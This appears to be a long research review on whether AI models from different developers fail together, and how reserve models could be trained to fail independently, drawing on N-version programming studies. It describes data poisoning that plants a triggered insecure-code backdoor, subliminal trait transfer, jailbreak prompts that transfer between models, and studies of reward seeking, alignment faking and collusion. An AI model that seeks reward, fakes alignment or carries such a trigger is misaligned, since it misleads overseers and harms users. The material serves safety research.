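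Each simulated market used only one AI model, so the experiment did not test a mixture. But the same comments misled all three models, which came from two developers. This suggests that switching models during such an event would have helped little. The comments also told the traders to act on the lower estimate, so the result may reflect instruction-following as much as poor judgement.

### Open-ended writing

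Many requests to a chatbot have no wrong answer, so researchers compare the wording and meaning of the responses instead. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. The average similarity between different models' responses to the same request was 71% to 82%, compared with 10% to 20% for responses chosen at random from the whole set. Models from different companies sometimes used the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a phone case.

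In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that responses to the same request are naturally more similar than responses to unrelated requests. They therefore compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the level used in the original Artificial Hivemind study as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains after accounting for the shared request.

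They also repeated its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found no sign of the two clusters of responses that the original study had described, but 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and people might choose rivers nearly as often. Similar writing suggests that the models' training has something in common, and Tieman and Markou's results link similar writing weakly to shared wrong answers. But a river metaphor is not a failure, and similar writing does not show that one model would fail when another does.

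### Overlapping text from the web

The most obvious thing developers share is the internet. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture on how developers train language models, describes pre-training on large amounts of web text as the usual first stage. If a false belief is common on the web, every model trained on web text may learn it, even if the developers have no contact with each other.

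Spiro tested whether models inherit human biases by comparing the two groups' forecasting errors. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Metaculus users' forecasts tended to be too high or too low on the same subjects as the models' later forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87. This fits the idea that models picked up biases from human writing. But the correlation rests on only five subject categories, and both sets of errors are calculated from the same outcomes, which could itself make them correlate. For questions settled after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, based on just 60 questions, so the pattern may not be stable.

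Shared training text could also contribute to the cross-developer correlation of 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found, since people repeat popular misconceptions online. To isolate this cause, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on web text that does not overlap and see whether their errors become less correlated. None of these studies did that, so overlapping text remains a plausible explanation, but nobody has measured its effect well.

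### Distillation

Distillation can pass one model's weaknesses directly to another developer's model. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, in which training eight models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced the number of attacks needed to break them all. Developers may also train on other models' outputs by accident, since the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. Jiang and colleagues list this contamination and shared data suppliers as possible reasons for the similar responses they found, but they tested neither. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models' outputs become less varied when developers train them on AI-written text.

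Some distillation uses a developer's own models as teachers, so it does not pass on a rival's flaws. Lambert describes a method in which a developer trains several specialist models and then distills their abilities into a single final model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced this method, and DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and recent GPT models also use it. But if the method itself tends to create some flaw, models from different developers could each acquire that flaw independently.

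### Shared starting weights

Many companies build their products by fine-tuning the same downloadable model, so a flaw in that model's weights can survive in all of those products. In the leaderboard regression, models with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. This supports the point only indirectly, because such models often, but not always, share their starting weights.

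Experiments suggest that models could also come to share traits through subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it (Cloud and colleagues, 2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They delete anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a student model on the rest. Afterwards, the student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student had different base models, which suggests that starting weights matter.

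If traits could easily spread this way, a developer could check every word of a training set and still give its model a hidden flaw. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. With LoRA, it was strongest for medium-sized additions and weak for very small or very large ones.

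Subliminal learning also depended on the instructions that came before each request. In one test, the student originally named wolves in 8.9% of its responses. After fine-tuning, this rose to 50.4% with the same instructions as in training, but only to 12.9% when the researchers left them out. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect. Subliminal learning is therefore a reason not to choose a reserve model with the same base as the active model, but it probably explains little of the overlap between models that developers trained from scratch.

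### Preference training

After pre-training, developers usually train a model to give answers that people or other models rate more highly. Begin and colleagues studied one such method, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more likely. They compared published versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after this step. The error correlation between agents running on the model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Adding reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers afterwards changed the correlation by only 0.03. In another model, the preference step raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.64, although that model's accuracy before the step was 54%, little better than guessing.

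This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more likely to fail together. It is weaker evidence about models from different developers, because in each comparison all the agents ran on the same model. A model that always gives the same answer to a question has an error correlation of 1 with its own copy, however different it is from other models. So the correlation may have risen only because training made the model's answers less random. Changing a setting to make Llama's answers less random, without any training, had a similar effect, raising the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85.

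*Narrowing the Horizon* reviews research that most consistently identifies post-training as the main reason models' outputs are less varied than their training data. The same caution applies here, because a model's outputs can become less varied without becoming more like those of other developers' models. Post-training could still make models more alike, since developers want similar qualities in an assistant and people who rate answers tend to like similar things. Spiro and Ross et al. each suggest this explanation for their results, but neither study tested it. A proper test would compare models from different developers before and after preference training. It would also help show whether changing only the post-training, the cheaper way to make a reserve model, would be enough.

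### Common benchmarks

Developers compare their models on many of the same public tests, which could make the models alike in two ways. A developer that tries several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best scores will remove weaknesses that the tests reveal but may leave others. If its rivals use the same tests, the same kinds of weakness can survive in all their models. Developers may also train on material that resembles the tests and contains the same errors, so that their models learn the same wrong answers.

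Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither the leaderboard study nor the market studies tested them. An experimenter could test them by giving two teams different benchmarks for choosing among the same candidate models, then measuring the chosen models' errors on a third set of questions. Until then, the main reason to count common benchmarks as a cause of shared mistakes is an analogy with shared test cases in conventional software.

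### Poisoned data

An attacker could also create a shared flaw deliberately. Suppose someone uploads thousands of programming examples to a public site, each containing the same unusual comment followed by insecure code. Three developers train their models on these examples, and the models then write sound code in every ordinary test but insecure code whenever the comment appears. A tester who compared the models' everyday errors would not detect this flaw, and might choose two of them as an active model and its reserve.

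Inspecting the data may not be enough to prevent this. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that training data can look harmless to reviewers who check its meaning and still produce unintended behaviour. The student may even pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait is not enough either. Nief and colleagues also mention that attackers might hide signals in training data, but their results suggest that subliminal signals would be a poor way to reach several developers, who use different base models, training methods and instructions. The effect of ordinary text containing a harmful pattern, like the insecure code, doesn't depend on such details.

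No public study appears to have traced one poisoned dataset into several developers' models. The risk still matters for a reserve, because an attacker would deliberately plant the same flaw in several models, and it would stay hidden until the attacker used it.

### Reinforcement learning and common bad habits

All the causes so far depend on something developers share, such as data, weights or tests. Separately trained models might also develop the same bad trait because their training rewards it, even if they share no data. Researchers worry most about reward seeking, in which a model learns to aim at whatever earns a high score in training instead of the task the score is meant to measure.

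Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for working out why particular traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that if computing power stays fixed and the training tasks become more varied, training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward seeking.

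As a simplified example, suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 practice attempts. With ten kinds of task, a model makes 100 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn a separate method for each one. With 1,000 kinds of task, it makes only one attempt at each and has little chance to learn any specialized method. But a general habit, such as working out what the automatic grader rewards and producing it, can earn a reward on all 1,000 attempts however many kinds of task there are. Variety therefore makes specialized methods harder to learn without weakening the general habit. The same reasoning applies to good general habits, such as checking one's work, so variety does not have to make a model worse.

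An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start of training can still dominate by the end if the tasks are varied enough. When the initial probability of reward seeking and the variety of tasks are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight line. Each tenfold fall in the initial probability can therefore be offset by multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly constant factor.

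Developers already train models the way this argument assumes. Lambert estimates that current models are trained on about a million environments (practice tasks with some means of scoring the result), and that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing than pre-training. If variety in environments does favour reward seeking, a reserve model from another developer could also seek reward, even if its developer copied nothing.

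The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They trained each version on invented documents describing the preferences of its grader and of its users or developers, then checked whose preferences it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too limited to produce the trait, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to reward seeking.

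Training can also make models differ. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own reward for each answer. The 60 results all differed. Some claimed to have feelings, one type professed loyalty to the Party, and another praised its own answers as complete and well structured in order to score highly. Zhong calls this a toy project, and commercial training differs because developers set the rewards and want broadly similar behaviour. But the experiment shows that models with the same starting weights and prompts can develop very different characters when they set their own rewards.

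### Wrong answers and failures of alignment

Correlations between models' test errors cannot be used to estimate how correlated their alignment failures are. Two models may both misread a contract because a clause is difficult, whereas two agents that both deceive their operators may understand the situation perfectly and share an inclination to act badly. Two models could therefore make very different factual errors but have the same bad inclination, or make many of the same errors even though only one of them has a bad inclination.

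Researchers also have much less data on whether training produces reward seeking. A leaderboard can compare two models on thousands of questions, but each training run provides only one case, so comparing o3 with Olmo 3 gives two. The number of cases will grow slowly because few developers train leading models from scratch and most do not release versions from different stages of training.

The closest thing to evidence about shared mistakes across developers comes from attacks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found single attacks that worked on models from several companies, and in Ross and colleagues' simulation the same false comments misled models from both Anthropic and Google. In both cases someone else was trying to manipulate the models, so the results don't show whether models from different developers would develop the same harmful aims without outside influence. So far, there are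 only theoretical arguments and a handful of experiments on that question.

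## Do separately written programs fail independently?

Software engineers faced the same question about ordinary programs in the 1970s and have since tested it in controlled experiments. They tested N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification, the document that states what the program must do. A computer then runs all the versions on every input and takes a vote.

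In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes how UCLA researchers developed the method from a "fundamental conjecture" that independent work would make identical faults much rarer. Some engineers made the stronger assumption that the versions would fail independently. If three versions each fail on 1 case in 1,000, independence implies that two or more fail together on only about 3 cases in a million. On that assumption, individual versions could be less reliable and need less testing, and someone suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and some Swedish railway signals ran on pairs of separately written programs.

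### Twenty-seven programs and a million cases

Knight and Leveson statistically tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read a set of radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

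The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used different cases for each program so that this screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

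Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyses the data, reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 expected if programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. The programmers worked at two universities 3,000 miles apart, but the separation gave little protection, since all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

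Knight and Leveson also published the number of joint failures for each pair of programs from different universities. These counts show how well one program would have backed up another. Version 8 failed on 323 cases, and the table shows how four programs from the other university did on them.

| Possible backup for version 8 | Its failures in a million cases | Its failures on version 8's 323 failed cases |
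|---|---|---|
| Version 18 | 115 | 0 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 (11%) |
| Version 25 | 97 | 94 (29%) |
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 (100%) |

Version 25 was about 100 times as reliable as version 22, the worst program in the experiment, but it would have been the worse backup for single cases. Version 20 would have been useless as a backup, though nothing in its overall record indicated this.

### The critics and the reply

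Avizienis and several former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a careless imitation of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics considered the programs poor because students had written them without a prescribed method, and thought 200 test cases were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own programs, and that the 200 cases only checked that each program was fit to enter the experiment. The programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published.

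Another objection was that the task was too small for programmers to solve in different ways. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for a later UCLA experiment on flight control. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA document was long because it specified which algorithms to use, which left less room for diversity. Both tasks were small by industrial standards.

The critics also disputed the definition of failure. They argued that if two of three versions give different wrong answers, the system has not produced a false result, because no wrong answer wins the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when it should has still failed.

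The critics' main claim was that UCLA's more rigorous process had produced different results. UCLA had reported few identical faults, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that it had not tested whether failures were independent. Two programs with different faults can still fail on the same case. A NASA study of 20 programs, which used a process close to UCLA's and involved one of the critics, ran that test and also rejected independence.

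Knight and Leveson made the stronger case about independence, but their critics were right that the development process matters. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that later projects with stricter communication rules and more testing had fewer shared faults. In one, 11 of 12 programs had no known faults after the final acceptance test. Such a process helps mainly by reducing faults of all kinds, and it doesn't make the remaining failures independent.

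In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting cut the average failure rate from about 700 cases in a million to about 40. They did not conclude that voting was useless, but they objected to relying on it for extreme reliability, such as the one failure in a billion hours expected of critical aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

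### The same task with coding agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Each of 23 models received the original specification and was asked to write the program in Pascal, in Python and in Rust. The models worked through five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening cases.

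Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, 3.7 times the 115 expected under independence. This ratio is lower than the students' tenfold excess, but it doesn't measure how many programs failed together, because a case counts as one joint failure whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The published figures fit a pattern in which 18 programs all failed on the same 419 cases and two others failed together on another 10. No more than eight of the students' programs ever failed together.

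Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote in every possible group of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups (68%) never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of the groups without failures avoided them because the individual programs were good. Of the 48 programs, 27 (56%) had no failures, so 10,296 of the groups contained at least two programs that never failed, which guaranteed a correct majority. Only 1,548 groups, or 9% of the total, avoided failure because their faulty programs failed on different cases.

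One very bad program also distorts the mean. It failed on 10,469 cases, more than half of all the failures, but two better programs can easily outvote it. Without it, the average single program would have failed on about 173 cases. The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students' did, but voting left about three times as many failures with the agents' programs, 131 cases in a million compared with 40 for the students'.

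### Hard and ambiguous specifications

Most of the agents' shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program with this mistake incorrectly calculates that the points don't fit.

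Nothing in the specification suggested this method. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages, so changing the language did not remove it. It also appeared with several coding tools, but changing the tool sometimes helped, since none of the Codex programs that passed the screening failed on any of the million cases.

A smaller group of failures came from real ambiguity. Two other conditions involve angles, and the specification didn't say which of two mathematically equivalent methods to use. The methods gave different results in borderline cases because every programmer had to compare numbers using a function of limited precision, which Knight and Leveson had supplied to prevent trivial disagreements over rounding. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which also failed in borderline cases for the same reason.

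Knight and Leveson attributed the students' mistake to a poor understanding of numerical calculation and believed that none of the shared faults came from the specification. Ron and colleagues blamed ambiguity in the same specification for the agents' similar mistake. Whether a task is hard or badly described is partly a matter of judgement, and the shared circle mistake shows that many programs can contain the same error even when the description is clear.

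Different mistakes can also make programs fail on the same cases. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced some of the students' joint failures to apparently unrelated errors. They concluded that certain special cases cause difficulty in several parts of a solution, and expected minor changes in working conditions to make little difference.

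Bishop describes another mechanism, called error masking. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any of several conditions is true. An error in checking one condition affects the result only when all the other conditions are false, because otherwise the alarm sounds anyway. If the other conditions are all false in a tenth of cases, two programs with unrelated internal errors will fail together about ten times as often as independence predicts. The anti-missile task contains many such steps, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case. But the NASA programs also failed together, even though they had little room for error masking.

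Across the early experiments, Bishop found that the specification was the main source of shared faults, usually because it was incomplete or ambiguous. Ordinary testing tended to miss these faults. In a German experiment on reactor safety software, specification faults were 12 of the 104 faults found during development but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testers who work from the same specification as the programmers can easily repeat its errors.

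However, ambiguity doesn't always produce the same mistake. In a project with teams in England, Norway and Finland, all the faults found by comparing the finished programs came from the specification. Five appeared in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two appeared in two programs. The project could find ambiguities that the teams had resolved differently by comparing the programs' outputs. An operator could likewise give a reserve model the active model's instructions and investigate where their answers differ.

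### Do stronger models fail more differently?

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests, as a real project would.

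Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which would have brought reliability to about 0.95. When one model wrote all five programs, the share was only 24%. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. No combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone.

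For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on general properties of a grid, such as its size, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Counting failure patterns would therefore have overstated the programs' diversity. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a backup may be most needed.

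The stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models. But on multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. This conflict has several possible explanations.

One difference is which models the studies compared. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, whereas Nogueira and colleagues compared each strong model with all the others, most of them weaker. Many of the weaker models made the same simple mistakes. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow, and the strongest models never made that mistake. A model that stops making common mistakes becomes less like the weak models, but it may still resemble other strong ones. Nogueira and colleagues didn't include the largest leading models, where any resemblance would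 matter most for a reserve.

The measure of overlap could also contribute. Like the error correlation, it has a lower maximum when two programs fail different numbers of tests. With ten tests, two programs that fail the same five score 3. If one fails five and the other fails only one of those, they score 1, even though the better program fails no test that the other passes. A strong model paired with a weak one can therefore look distinct just because it fails less often. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, differed widely in accuracy. But this pair also achieved the largest share of the possible gain from voting, which suggests the measure isn't the whole explanation.

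The tasks differ too. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and an error in the answer key makes strong models appear to share a mistake. Nogueira and colleagues checked their tests against several solutions written by people, which should make such errors rarer. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of task, compare models of equal accuracy and use one measure throughout. Until then, neither trend can safely guide the choice of a reserve.

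### From voting to a standby

A standby needs only one of two programs to be right, so results for pairs apply to it more directly than results for votes. The figures from Ron and colleagues imply that 974 of the 1,128 possible pairs of agents' programs (86%) never failed on the same case. Pairs averaged about 57 joint failures, compared with 131 failures for a vote among three. With perfect detection of failures, one backup would therefore have protected better than two extra voters.

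Most of the faulty programs failed only on the same 419 cases, and 18 programs failed on all of these. For a program that failed only on these cases, a randomly chosen backup would have had a 36% chance of sharing the fault and failing on all 419. Otherwise, the backup would have handled all 419 correctly.

These results assume that someone always knows which program is right. In conventional software, the equivalent of a standby is the recovery block, which checks the main version's answer with an acceptance test and runs a second version if the answer fails. *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Kanoun and Laprie, 1990) compares this arrangement mathematically with voting among three versions. If each version fails independently with probability q, version failures cause the recovery block to fail with probability q² and the vote to fail with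 probability about 3q². But the acceptance test has to be written for each application, so it is more likely to contain errors than a simple vote.

The two arrangements also fail differently. When a majority of voting versions make the same mistake, the system accepts the wrong answer. If both versions in a recovery block make that mistake, a sound acceptance test still rejects both answers, so the operator knows that neither is right. In this model, a recovery block lets a wrong answer through only if the test itself is faulty, for example because it is based on the same misunderstanding as the version it checks.

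A shared specification can cause separately written programs to fail in the same way. In the project with teams in three countries, everyone considered the original programs perfect until a later comparison with new versions revealed a fault common to the originals. An incorrect acceptance test had let it through.

An operator's instructions serve as an AI model's specification. Suppose a hospital tells its model to list each patient's current medicines but doesn't say what to do about a drug that a doctor has paused before surgery. The model leaves the drug out, and nobody reminds the patient to start taking it again. A reserve model from another developer may interpret the instruction the same way, and an automatic check based on that instruction will approve both lists. To prevent this, someone has to correct the instruction or check the list against another source, such as the pharmacy's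 records.

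## How would reserve models be trained and chosen?

Correcting an operator's instructions removes one shared cause of failure, but most of the others come from training. A developer who wants a useful reserve model therefore has to decide which parts of the training to change. The options, from cheapest to most expensive, are the random seed, the post-training, the pre-training data, the architecture (the design of the network) and the organisation that trains the model. The expensive changes remove more of the shared causes, though fewer than their cost might suggest, while the cheap ones leave most of them in place.

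### Random seeds

Training depends partly on chance. A number called the random seed sets the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples. A developer can get a second model for the price of one more fine-tuning run by changing only the fine-tuning seed.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times from the same pre-trained weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test examples, the models' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the models on sentences that defeat shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences with the same words mean the same thing. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentences like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

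The runs would have been poor backups for one another on the familiar examples. Any two gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average, which implies that when one run was wrong, another was also wrong more than three quarters of the time. All 100 runs failed on the same 526 of 9,815 examples, about a third of a typical run's errors, although some of those examples were arguably mislabeled. On the unfamiliar sentences, two runs could behave very differently, and their scores on the familiar examples didn't predict which would do better. A developer could therefore fine-tune many copies and keep the one that handles unfamiliar cases best, but even the best of the 100 runs was only a little better than guessing on the swapped sentences.

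A larger model shows the same mixture of stable and unstable behaviour. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. The scores varied more between these runs than after any change to the data or method. Three runs are too few to estimate this variation well, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the scores is 2.3 to 27.7 percentage points. The share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, but all three runs always reasoned in Greek, as they were trained to.

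### How much each stage of training matters

To separate the effects of different training stages, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separately pre-trained three models on each of 25 data collections. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models of a billion parameters each. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each model, 20 times per prompt, and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

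In the table, a prompt "reliably" beats a model if it succeeds at least nine times in ten.

| How the two models differ | Correlation of their failure rates | Chance that a prompt that reliably beats one reliably beats the other | Second model's failure rate on the tenth of prompts that most often beat the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New post-training seed only | 0.984 | 75% | 99% of the first model's |
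| New pre-training run on the same data | 0.811 | 61% | 93% of the first model's |
| New pre-training run on different data | 0.779 | 59% | 92% of the first model's |

A new post-training seed barely changes the correlation, a new pre-training run accounts for most of the reduction, and new data reduces it a little more. But the last column shows that a model with a separate pre-training run and different data still failed 92% as often as the first model on the prompts that most often beat the first model. An attacker with a collection of strong prompts would therefore lose little effectiveness when the operator switched to the reserve.

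The true overlap may be smaller, because the automatic judge missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53%, and Chang and colleagues lowered this to 28% after checking a sample. The most effective attack template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with a shared pre-training run, but in only 27% of pairs with separate runs on the same data.

Retraining from the same seed would not reproduce the active model either. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run with its original seed on their own machines, the resulting models were only slightly more like the original than models from other seeds were (0.844 against 0.814). Small differences in how the processors calculate apparently changed the course of training. The models in the first row of the table share one particular set of trained weights.

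### New post-training on the same base

A developer can build a reserve model from the active model's pre-trained weights and replace all the later training. This removes causes of shared failure such as errors in the active model's preference data, but not any that come from pre-training.

Chang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with other safety data and again found that separate pre-training runs lowered the correlation by about 0.18. However, both models in each pair used the same safety data, so this doesn't measure how much different safety data would lower the correlation between two models built on one base.

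In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared how pretraining and instruction data affect a model's cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to an identical one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases. The patterns of bias grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data. The result was the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

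These findings support Hubinger's view that fine-tuning leaves much of a model unchanged, although they concern biases and refusals rather than the underlying aims Hubinger had in mind. Post-training may also change current leading models more than it changed the models in these studies, because Chang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning and Itzhak and colleagues used lighter fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on the scale leading developers now use might change a model more, but making a reserve that way would no longer be cheap.

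### Aligning the reserve by a different method

A developer can also change the method of alignment, which matters most for the failures that ordinary test questions don't reveal. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is vulnerable to five of them:

- The model becomes far more capable, or does so very suddenly.
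- It learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

The other two conditions are collusion between AI systems and an unwillingness to accept the technique's drawbacks, including any loss of performance. The table shows how much a reserve model aligned by each of the other techniques would have in common with an active model aligned by RLHF.

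| Technique for the reserve | How it works | Conditions shared with RLHF, out of five | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the model's answers against written principles | 5 | Collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 5 | Collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | 4 | Collusion, perhaps cost |
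| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | None listed |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger model learns from the results | 1 | Cost |
| Scientist AI | The model explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 0 or 1 | Cost, perhaps collusion |

The figure for iterated amplification may be too low, because Dung and Mai's discussion also mentions deception and collusion, which their table leaves out.

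Replacing human raters with an AI that follows written principles would do little to make a reserve independent, even if a company described the two methods as quite different. Both would fail if, for example, the model had learned to fake good behaviour. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, which is dangerous generalisation from training. Dung and Mai recommend research into combining them in one model, though this may not be possible.

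With a reserve, the two alignment techniques don't need to be compatible, because a developer can use one on the active model and the other on the reserve. But each model is then protected by only one technique, and Dung and Mai's argument for several layers of protection assumes that all the layers protect the same system.

Lower capability may also matter less in a reserve model. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid Scientist AI and iterated amplification because the resulting models would be less capable than competitors' models. A model on standby doesn't have to win customers, and a publicly funded project could accept some loss of performance. But a Scientist AI could at most answer questions and check what other systems do, so it could not take over work that requires an agent.

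All of this rests on reasoning about the techniques, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They know of no leading model trained by debate or iterated amplification, so a reserve of either kind would have to wait for further research.

### New pre-training

Once a developer is paying for another pre-training run, using different data adds comparatively little to the cost. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the data had a small effect on which prompts made a model fail, but a larger effect on how often models failed. It accounted for 49% of the variation between models' average failure rates, compared with 32% for the particular pre-training run and 19% for the post-training seed.

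Poisoned data is another reason to train reserve models on different sources, since a model trained on the same text as the main one would probably pick up the same hidden flaw.

It is uncertain whether separate runs would differ as much in much larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of small models trained from different seeds. The predictions diverged when the models began to use context, then slowly became more alike. This convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in the smallest. Predictions of rare words stayed much further apart than predictions of common ones.

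If that continues at larger sizes, separately trained models would agree on ordinary cases and differ on rare ones, where a reserve needs to differ. But the largest model in that study had only 410 million parameters. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between separate runs on the same data was 0.78 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.77 for 300 million and 0.81 for a billion, with no clear trend. A single run can also turn out unusual. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 pre-training runs of five small models and found that most developed very similarly but a few were outliers.

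### Splitting the data

The simplest way to give two models different data is to divide the available text between them, but each then learns from less. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* describes an experiment on this trade-off. The researchers divided a fixed amount of text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small pre-trained model and fine-tuned each copy on its share. They then pooled the text the copies generated, divided it among the copies as new training data, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

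The single model with all the data predicted real text best at first, but it got worse as it kept learning from its own output. The group of four had the best average over all ten rounds. The group of sixteen started weak because each copy had so little text, but it improved. With a larger model, sixteen copies did best over the ten rounds.

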